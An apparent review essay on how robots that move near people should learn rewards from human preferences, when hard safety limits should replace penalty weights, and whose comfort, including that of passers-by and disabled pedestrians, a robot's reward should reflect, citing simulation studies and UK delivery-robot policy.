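In the corridor, suppose φ contains two numbers, the distance to the person and whether the robot stays left. Route A is (0.4, 0) and route B is (1.0, 1). If the reason is distance, ψ is (1, 0). The remainder differs only in the second number, so the penalty is the square of the weight on staying left. Training therefore pushes that weight towards zero.

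The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. In the test, they swapped the colours. When the task was to pick up a cube and training covered two tasks, a reward learned without reasons ranked 60% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly, compared with 82% for this version of the method, which uses reasons. With camera images and four training tasks, the figures were 53% and 96%. The method still reached 78% on the two-task test when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. The researchers report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods after such changes, and up to twice the performance for robots that used the learned reward on a new task, although the method was not the best on every task.

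A computer generated all the preferences and reasons, so the stated reason was always relevant. People's reasons are less reliable. In a study by Haselberger and colleagues, only 15% of passengers clearly noticed that the driving styles reacted differently to oncoming trucks, yet the trucks made passengers significantly less relaxed in every style except the one that moved furthest away. If a passenger says gentle braking relaxed her when it was really the car's position in the lane, this method will make the reward function favour gentle braking.

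*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* used people's reasons as well as their choices to train a reward model. The researchers collected human answers to 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot's motions, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Their network predicts both the preferred motion and the tags. They also tested *regularisation*, a penalty on rewards that are large or change abruptly, which needs no reasons. Three people then chose between unlabelled pairs of motions. The table gives the results for two strengths of the learned reward, 0.1 and 0.2.

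| Reward learned from | Success (0.1 / 0.2) | Preferred by people (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Preferences, with regularisation | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| Preferences and reasons, with regularisation | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Adding reasons to preferences helped a lot, but regularisation helped at least as much without asking people for anything more. Adding reasons to regularisation brought no consistent gain. The benefit may have been small because predicting the tags doesn't force the reward to depend on them. All the obstacles were stationary, and the test didn't reverse any misleading pattern from training, so it provides little evidence about causal confusion near people.

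### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies follows people who live with a robot that has learned from them. A better test could use a delivery robot in a hospital corridor. Researchers would record staff walking past each other, then ask the same staff to compare ways the robot passes people and give reasons for their choices. They would fit one reward to the walks, one to the comparisons, and one to the comparisons and reasons together. A fourth would come from published comfort curves. The robot would use each reward for two weeks, in random order and under the same safety limits. Staff would not know which reward it was using.

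The training data would deliberately leave out some situations, such as people pushing beds or walking on the other side. Staff would rate the robot at the end of each fortnight, and sensors would record how often they had to step aside. Comparing these ratings with ones from the first day would show whether opinions change with familiarity, which a ride of a few minutes in a simulator cannot show.

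If the reward learned from the walks did as well as the other three, people's behaviour would be a good enough guide in that corridor, and designers could skip the questions. If the comparison reward did well in familiar situations but badly in new ones, causal confusion would be the likely cause, and the performance of the reward trained with reasons should drop less. If all four did badly around beds, the robot would probably lack a feature that matters there.

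The experiment would need roughly 35 people to detect a gap in comfort as large as the one between the passive style and people's own steering, based on the spread of ratings that Haselberger and colleagues report. It would need about 140 to detect a gap half that size.

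## Whether a penalty can replace a safety limit

Even a reward that described people's wishes perfectly would let a robot trade one wish for another. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for hitting somebody. A shortcut saves one second and adds a collision risk of 1 in 2,000. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, less than the 1 point saved, so the robot takes the shortcut. Over 2,000 such shortcuts, it saves about 33 minutes and hits one person on average.

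The highest risk the robot will accept is the time saved divided by the penalty:

| Time saved | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10 seconds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 minute | 1 in 17 | 1 in 17,000 |

If a robot gains 60 points for each minute it saves and loses 1,000 for hitting someone, it would accept up to a 6% chance of hitting someone to save a minute. An infinite penalty doesn't help either, because almost every movement near people carries some risk. Those movements would all have an expected score of minus infinity, so the robot couldn't rank them.

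Published penalties can be much milder. The main reward in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for hitting a person. If a collision ends the run, a route with collision risk p is worth about 1 − 1.5p, ignoring discounting and the smaller terms, so it beats staying put whenever p is below two-thirds. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns up to 50 for staying near its user and loses 200 for coming too close to an obstacle. The paper calls this penalty "an absolute safety override", but the robot would still accept a risk of nearly 1 in 4 of incurring it in exchange for one full reward. A trained robot may seldom face such a choice, but these rewards don't prevent it from taking the risk.

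### When a price does the work of a limit

There is a good mathematical defence of penalties. Suppose the corridor robot should minimise its average time while keeping average intrusion at or below b. *Duality* replaces the limit with a price λ, called a multiplier, and the robot minimises

E[time] + λ(E[intrusion] − b)

For any λ of zero or more, the lowest value of this sum can't exceed the shortest time possible under the limit, because a policy that meets the limit makes the second term zero or negative. The best multiplier makes this lowest value as large as possible. If that largest value equals the shortest time under the limit, the problem has no *duality gap*.

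*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that replacing limits on average totals with suitably weighted penalties leaves no gap in the optimal value, if rewards stay within fixed bounds and some policy meets every limit with room to spare. The proof relies on the fact that results can be mixed. If one policy is fast and intrusive and another is slow and polite, some third policy achieves any given weighted average of their results, so every optimal trade-off is also optimal under some choice of penalty weights.

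In the corridor, let b be 1/4. The best policy takes route B five times in six, for an average of 10.83 seconds. With λ = 2, route A scores 10 + 2(2/3 − 1/4) and route B scores 11 + 2(1/6 − 1/4), and both come to 10.83.

But because the routes tie at w = 2, a robot with that weight has no reason to take route B five times in six, and with any other weight it takes the same route every time. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a robot must spend a third of its time in each of two regions and no fixed weights ensure that it does. The paper's remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot works. In the corridor, w would rise after each pass on route A and fall after each pass on route B, staying close to 2.

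The right multiplier also changes with the building. A robot with w tuned to 4 in the first corridor would brush past everyone in the corridor whose wide route takes ten seconds longer, because the routes there tie at w = 20. The limit b = 1/4 means the same thing in both corridors. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that suitable weights depend on how the environment responds to the robot's actions, which designers usually don't know in advance.

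The theorem doesn't cover a budget of zero collisions, because no policy can meet that limit with room to spare. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that a gap can also appear when the limit has to hold across a range of possible environments. Limits for robots near people usually have to do so, because nobody knows exactly how the people will move.

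A penalty may also be unable to reproduce a limit on each pass, whatever its weight. If the first corridor also had a route C that took 10.7 seconds and passed at 0.72 metres, its intrusion would be 0.4. With a limit of 0.4 on each pass, route C would be the fastest route allowed. But no w would make the robot choose it, because it beats route A only when w is above 2.6 and route B only when w is below 1.3. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same for a simple problem in which every weight gives a solution that either breaks the limit or is more cautious than the limit requires. A designer could fix the corridor by adding a large penalty that starts when intrusion exceeds 0.4, but this would in effect be a limit.

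Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. An engineer who lowers w from 4 to 1 appears to be tuning the software, but if she lowers a minimum distance from 0.5 to 0.35 metres, a hospital manager can see the change and check it with a tape measure. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences that are negotiable. A fixed penalty can sometimes enforce a limit too. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), one fixed penalty kept a four-legged robot's body within its tilt limits throughout learning, while a robot rewarded only for speed tilted more than 30 degrees.

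### What a limit costs

Suppose the corridor robot must never pass within 0.5 metres of a person. This limit rules out route A at any w. If a parked bed then blocks route B, the robot stands still until the bed or the person moves. Without the limit, a robot with w = 4 would wait at most one second for route B to clear, because route A scores only 1 point lower.

Most people would probably rather have a light robot creep past them at 0.4 metres than block the corridor, but they probably wouldn't want a heavy cart to pass that close at walking speed. The robot could also ask the person to move. A minimum distance that ignores speed is a crude limit, and one that accounted for speed would avoid some of the problems it causes.

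Crowds make the problem worse. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the *freezing robot problem*, in which a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe once its surroundings become complex enough. One cause is growing uncertainty about where people will be. If a walker might drift half a metre to either side each second, her possible positions after three seconds span three metres from side to side.

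Better predictions of each person don't solve this. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. They would make room for the robot, but a planner that predicts their paths without accounting for how they react to the robot finds no gap. In one of Trautman's trials, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

Trautman predicts the movements of the robot and the people together. The model multiplies the predictions for each individual by a term that makes near-collisions unlikely, so in the most probable outcome everyone moves over a little. It doesn't assume that people will give way to whatever the robot does. Trautman and Patel warn in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* that such an assumption would produce an obnoxious and potentially dangerous robot.

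In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested several planners on a real robot in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, completing 488 runs. According to Trautman and Patel's figures, the planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner. So excessive caution can make a robot less safe as well as slower. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved, and none of the planners coped reliably with the densest crowds.

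A robot can also avoid places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) reports that this reduced freezing by more than 80% in challenging scenarios.

Penalties can cause freezing too. *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with a large safety penalty, robots may wander instead of moving towards their goal. Safety filters, for their part, sometimes stop robots because of poor perception. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three filters that rely on camera images. At one setting, the filter that used a representation learned for safety blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two.

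### The same task with a penalty and with a limit

*SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares penalties with limits fairly directly. A simulated robot learned to cross a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 moving people, who couldn't see it and so never made room. In one version, the reward included a fixed penalty whenever the robot entered a buffer around a person's current or predicted positions. In another, training adjusted the penalty's multiplier to keep total intrusion near a set limit. A third version limited the collision rate instead. The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which a fifth of the people could walk faster than anyone in training.

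| Version | Collisions | Travel time (s) | Time in people's paths | Collisions with faster walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intrusion cost | 5.9% | 13.4 | 8.8% | 23.0% |
| Intrusion penalty | 5.1% | 13.5 | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| Intrusion limit | 2.9% | 17.5 | 2.7% | 12.8% |
| Collision limit | 5.7% | 19.9 | 4.7% | 17.3% |

The intrusion limit prevented about two collisions per 100 runs and added about four seconds to each run, or roughly three minutes of extra travel for each collision avoided. A designer who set the collision penalty at 1,000 seconds would accept that trade. The penalised robot had only one weight for intrusion, so a different weight might have matched the limit. The result does show that automatic adjustment found a safer balance than that one weight did. When the simulated people followed a different walking model, the gap was much smaller, with 1.6% collisions for the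 penalty and 1.0% for the limit.

The robots trained with limits didn't reliably meet them either. Yao and colleagues set the collision limit at 3%, but their robot collided in 5.7% of ordinary tests and 17.3% of tests with faster walkers. A limit used only in training affects what the robot learns, but nothing enforces it afterwards.

A safety filter keeps checking while the robot runs. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) compared filters and penalties in 1,000 simulated layouts with stationary obstacles and no people.

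| Safety method in training | Filter while running | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51.4% |
| Penalty | No | 91.9% |
| Filter | Yes | 98.8% |
| Filter | No | 38.7% |
| Penalty and filter | Yes | 99.0% |
| Penalty and filter | No | 92.7% |

Adding a penalty made almost no difference while the filter was on. When the filter was off, the robot trained only with a filter did worse than one trained without any safety method, probably because it had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. The penalty is therefore useful as a backup if the filter fails. Yang and colleagues present training with both the filter and the penalty as a way to do without a filter later, and their humanoid avoided real obstacles without one. In simulation, however, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%, which would be hard to justify near people.

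Well-chosen penalties can make excessive force much less common. In *ContactRL* (2025), a robot that makes contact with people exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of runs when it was rewarded only for reaching its target. Adding a force term to the reward cut this to 13% without changing the completion time, and adding terms for smoothness and proximity cut it to 0.2%. At that rate, a robot that makes 500 contacts a day would still exceed 50 newtons about once a day.

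Filters also let some violations through. *CarryOn* (2026) tested robot policies on a benchmark that includes avoiding a person's hand. One policy still committed violations in 52.6% of episodes after training on 19,664 safe demonstrations. For another policy, the violation rate was 42.0% with an earlier runtime shield and 17.2% with a new one. But with the new shield, the robot completed its task without a violation in only 14.8% of episodes. In most of the others, it avoided violations but did not complete the task.

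The collision rates and travel times from Yao and colleagues and the success rates from Yang and colleagues come only from simulation. They can't show whether people would be more comfortable around the slower robot or would just have it in their way for longer.

### Limits for injury and weights for comfort

The evidence favours using both a penalty and a limit. Serious injury should fall under a limit, because saving a few minutes cannot justify the risks in the first table. The reward can handle comfort, since it is acceptable for the robot to make people slightly less comfortable to avoid blocking a corridor. Yao and colleagues combine the two by keeping a collision penalty in the reward and setting a limit on intrusion.

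This settles much of the dispute about form, but people can still disagree about what the limit should assume. At 0.3 metres per second, the robot from the braking example stops within about 6 centimetres, including reaction time. It could safely edge towards two people standing together and wait for them to part. The industrial formula requires it to stay 0.75 metres from each person at that speed, mostly because the person might walk into the robot. In a crowd with one person for every two square metres, neighbours stand about 1.4 metres apart, so the robot could never pass between them. A designer who wants it to work there has to allow gentle contact or assume that people will take some care.

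Some harms suit neither a safety limit nor a penalty weight. A robot that rolls silently round a corner may startle an elderly man so badly that he falls and breaks a hip. That injury is too serious to trade for a few seconds saved, but a distance limit won't prevent it, because the danger depends on whether he saw the robot coming. Lower speeds at corners and a warning sound would help, though they wouldn't guarantee that he noticed the robot.

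Stopping can also injure someone, even if the robot doesn't fall over as a humanoid might. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that hard braking may spill a hot drink and that dropping an object may hurt somebody. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared tilts the surface of a cup of tea by about 14 degrees, which raises the tea a centimetre at the rim of a mug 8 centimetres wide, even before it sloshes. The robot can avoid this by driving slowly enough to brake gently, but only if its designer anticipated the risk of a spill.

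The hardest cases are those where preventing one injury risks causing another. Suppose the robot waiting behind the parked bed is carrying an emergency drug. The 0.5-metre limit protects the person in the corridor from a bruise, but the delay could kill the patient. A strict limit gives the delay no weight, and a reward based on delivery time penalises it the same as any other late delivery. Someone has to either decide beforehand which injury matters more or be close enough to move the bed.

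## Whose comfort the robot should serve

A safety limit rules out certain motions near anyone. Within that limit, the reward determines how the robot treats people, and people want different treatment. A designer can fit one reward to everyone's answers, a separate one to each person, or one to each group of people. Researchers who debate this choice usually have the robot's users in mind, but many of the people a robot passes are not users.

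### One reward, many rewards or a few

Pooling is attractive mainly because it provides more data. Ten choices in the corridor put w between 1.7 and 7.9, and ten answers from a single person would leave about as much doubt. A thousand pooled answers would narrow the range to roughly 4.5 to 5.1, if everyone has the same w. One reward also produces one policy, which a manufacturer can test once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered leg exoskeletons. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation, and a company could hardly repeat these steps for every wearer's policy.

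Supporters of personal rewards reply that a precise average may not fit any actual person. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites an experiment in which 40% of people approached a robot to a distance normally reserved for close friends. It also reports that timid and nervous people wanted more room and proactive people wanted less. Engineers need to approve a separate safety filter only once, which weakens the argument about certification. But a filter doesn't help much with an exoskeleton, because the learned gait itself might make the wearer fall.

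Learning one reward for each group of people is a compromise between learning a single reward for everyone and learning one for each person. Each group's reward draws on many people's answers, and a regulator has perhaps five policies to inspect, compared with one for a shared reward or a thousand for individual rewards.

### What averaging does

Suppose half of a hospital's staff want the robot to pass quickly at 0.5 metres, so that it is soon gone, and the other half want it to pass slowly at 1.5 metres. The table gives each group's reward for three ways of passing.

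| Pass | Staff who want it near and fast | Staff who want it wide and slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m at 1.2 m/s | 0 | −4 |
| 1.0 m at 0.8 m/s | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 m at 0.4 m/s | −4 | 0 |

A designer pools everyone's comparisons, with β = 1. The answers split evenly between the near pass and the wide one. The first half of the staff pick the near pass over the middle one 73% of the time and the second half do so 5% of the time, so the near pass wins 39% of those comparisons. The wide pass loses to the middle one by the same margin. The fitted reward therefore ranks the middle pass first, though it is nobody's favourite.

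A simpler reward whose only social term is a weight multiplied by distance does worse, because the two halves' answers cancel and the fitted weight is zero. The robot then ignores distance in a building where everyone cares about it, and any reward for saving time makes it pass everyone at 0.5 metres.

The middle pass is a tolerable compromise, since everyone loses 1 point, while people lose an average of 2 with either of the others. But with two separate rewards, nobody would lose any. Pooling is also worse for the minority when the split is less even. If 80% of the staff want the near pass, the pooled reward ranks it first, and the other 20% lose 4 points every time the robot goes by, even though the designer counted their answers equally.

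### Sorting people into groups

Kim and colleagues' method sorts users into groups and learns each group's reward function at the same time. Each user labels short clips of robot motion as good or bad, and different users can label different clips.

Before using any labels, the method trains a network called an *encoder* on all the users' clips together. This gives the encoder many kinds of motion to learn from, whereas one user's clips may show only a few. It learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action, and to summarise the state and action in 128 numbers. The researchers then freeze it. The encoder never receives the labels, so careless ones can't distort it.

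A small second network for each group turns those 128 numbers into a reward. If R is a clip's average reward per step, the model assumes that a member of the group will call the clip good with probability

P(good) = 1 / [1 + exp(−R)]

For each group, the method multiplies the probabilities that the group's reward gives to a user's labels. It normally places her in the group with the highest product. Suppose she has labelled three clips. One group's reward gives her labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.50 and 0.06, so she joins the first group.

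Kim and colleagues then train each group's reward on its members' labels, and they alternate between sorting and training for eight rounds. Labels from non-members also count, at 5% of the normal weight, so that the reward for a group with two or three members doesn't fit every mistake they make. The paper proves that alternating never worsens the overall measure of fit, though this doesn't guarantee the best grouping. Finally, they train one policy for each group.

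The researchers tested the method on four simulated walking and running bodies with 30 scripted users, who gave different weights to qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. Policies for two, three or five groups of users generally served users better than one pooled policy or 30 personal ones. This held for the average user, for the worst-off 30%, and for a measure that falls when some users do much worse than others. The advantage mostly remained when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels.

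The best choice depended on how many labels each user gave. On a one-legged hopping body, group rewards clearly beat both personal and pooled rewards with 10 to 50 labels per user. With 500, personal rewards gave the best average. At ten seconds per clip, a person would need almost an hour and a half to give 500 labels. The pooled reward worked well for the worst-off users when labels were few, but its results for them dropped sharply between 100 and 500 labels. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to increasingly conflicting answers.

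These experiments show how much data each approach needs, but not whether real people fall into groups. The scripts for the simulated users all used the same three qualities and the same cut-off for "good", and no one stood near a robot during the tests.

Work on language models supports the general idea. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, found that separate reward models for groups of workers matched each group's preferences better. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether a single model can infer a new person's reward from a few examples. This could let a robot adapt to each person without hundreds of labels, but a regulator would have to approve a machine whose behaviour changed with each user.

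### How people differ, and for how long

Grouping people by country can miss much larger differences within each country. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan about a street-cleaning robot the size of a large washing machine. Average acceptance was 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan, and nationality accounts for only about 1% of the variation. It accounts for about 5% of the variation in how physically threatening people expected the robot to be, which averaged 2.52 in Germany and 3.27 in Japan. Participants saw one picture and a description, so their answers may not match how they would feel beside the machine. Culture may matter more for how much distance people want from a robot, since the review *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites a study in which Arab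 and German participants preferred different distances.

The effect of age on people's comfort near robots is hard to separate from the effect of experience. In *User Localization During Human-Robot Interaction*, children aged 8 to 10 kept more than 2 metres from a robot called Maggie, while older children and adults came within about 1 metre. However, the adults had met Maggie before. *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* found that older adults trusted a robot more than young adults did, possibly because they knew less about how robots fail. If so, a robot shouldn't pass closer to older people just because they trust it.

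Disability can change which features matter as well as their weights. Living Streets' *Delivery robots on UK pavements* (2026), a letter from a British walking charity to the transport secretary, warns that white canes and guide dogs don't reliably detect delivery robots. A wheelchair user may also be unable to get round one if there is no dropped kerb nearby. Under the corridor formula, a robot parked 1.2 metres from her causes no intrusion even if it blocks the only dropped kerb, and averaging preferred distances would not reveal the problem. The charity's policy page, *Delivery Robots*, says that a robot blocked a student in this way at the University of Pittsburgh.

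People also get used to robots quickly. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found that novices working close to a robot hesitated less after about 30 minutes, though they all had a technical or scientific background and the robot never failed or changed how it moved. *A proxemics game* describes a longer study in which people let a robot come closer over the first one or two sessions, and then their preferred distance stayed fairly steady. A reward fitted to first-day answers will therefore tend to give regular users more room than they want a week later.

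Updating the reward would fix that for the users but could make things worse for everyone else. Suppose an owner's w falls from 4 to 1.5 as she gets used to her delivery robot. The robot learns this from her answers and switches to route A, but the strangers it meets in the corridor have not had time to get used to it.

### The passer-by who gives no feedback

An owner who wants fast deliveries trains the robot, and passers-by put up with the result. Pooled, group and personal rewards all fail to solve this because they depend on answers that passers-by haven't given. Kim and colleagues' method can't place a stranger in a group without some labels from her.

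Few passers-by are likely to volunteer feedback about their comfort. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a robot on city streets, most people walked past without noticing it. A sound drew more glances, but a robot that demands attention to ask people about their comfort is a nuisance.

A robot could instead learn from how passers-by move. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* analysed crowd recordings and found that pedestrians left more room around robots than around other people, by up to about 0.35 metres in one dataset. In uncrowded conditions in that dataset, they also left about 0.4 metres more for each extra metre per second of robot speed. But the extra room shrank to about 0.20 metres in dense crowds, probably because people had nowhere to go. A robot that judged comfort from distance alone would infer that people in crowds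 mind it less.

Even asking people directly wouldn't establish how much one person's delay should count against another's discomfort. Suppose a passer-by compares route A, which passes close to her, with route B, which takes a second longer. She has little reason to accept route A, however long the detour, because somebody else bears the delay. The owner has the opposite incentive, since she waits for the parcel but doesn't get brushed in the corridor.

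### Weights, minimums and public rules

Some researchers put that judgement into the reward as a weight, as Sun and colleagues did with their courtesy term. For the simulated reward in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), the researchers chose weights of 0.30 for the robot's progress, 0.10 for clearance from pedestrians and −0.20 for how far the robot makes pedestrians deviate from their path.

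In the corridor, suppose the owner's own w is 1, and that a passer-by would give up 4 seconds of her own time to avoid one unit of intrusion. If the robot counts her seconds at a fraction α of the owner's, its cost is

time + (1 + 4α) × intrusion

The robot takes route B when 1 + 4α is above 2, so it only has to value her time at more than a quarter of the owner's. An owner who is free to choose α has an incentive to set it to zero. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a general framework for decisions that affect several parties, gives each party a separate reward, but it assumes that they all report their preferences honestly, and an owner in a hurry could exaggerate how much a delay matters.

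A fixed minimum removes the owner's discretion. Living Streets asks the British government to treat pedestrian safety and accessibility as "baseline requirements", though it would rather have no robots on pavements at all. A minimum shouldn't be based on the average pedestrian's preference, because someone who would accept 0.5 metres usually loses little if the robot leaves 1.5, while someone who needs 1.5 metres may lose a lot if it leaves 0.5. This is a reason to base the minimum on the people who need the most room, even though deliveries would be slower and some pavements would be too narrow for the robot to use.

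British delivery robots travel at up to 4 miles per hour, according to Living Streets. If a robot at that speed took as long to react and brake as the industrial arm described earlier, the industrial formula would require it to stay about 2.5 metres from a person ahead of it. That formula is for workplaces, so a public body would have to write its own rule for pavements.

Public bodies have made very different choices about delivery robots. Living Streets lists bans in Toronto and a large part of Chicago, pilot schemes in San Francisco and Vancouver, and a law in Pennsylvania that classes the robots as pedestrians. Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026) reports that the British government plans trials that local leaders can choose to join. Companies want clear rules, and Starship, the largest operator, has linked a promise of 555 British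 jobs to a change in the law.

Living Streets worries about who will shape those rules. It says Starship opened a base in Sheffield without telling councillors or planning officers, whereas the government says existing robots operate in partnership with local authorities. The charity also cites research that Starship's early presence in California let it influence the permit laws there. On its campaign page, *Pavement Overload*, it says the people most at risk "had no say whatsoever". Experts have a clearer way to contribute. For example, HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots* is a survey for a group drafting standards on matters including distance, aimed mainly at people with relevant expertise.

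The public is sceptical, at least before they see the robots. Living Streets cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of people in the UK said delivery robots should not be on pavements, but it gives neither the sample size nor the dates. Miki Kuusi, chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, said in Business Matters that such fears arise "on paper" and that the robots blend in once people see them. He may be right about most pedestrians, because people get used to robots quickly and few noticed the one in the street study, but blending in doesn't help people who can't see the robot.

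The British trials could provide better evidence. UK Parliament's *Delivery Services* records a ministerial promise to use them to study the effect on pedestrians, "particularly the most vulnerable groups", and to consult the public before any permanent rules take effect. To do this properly, researchers will need to include people who have stopped using the pavement. If a blind man starts taking taxis because robots keep blocking his way, the robots' sensors will record fewer conflicts, and a reward trained on their data will score his absence as an improvement.
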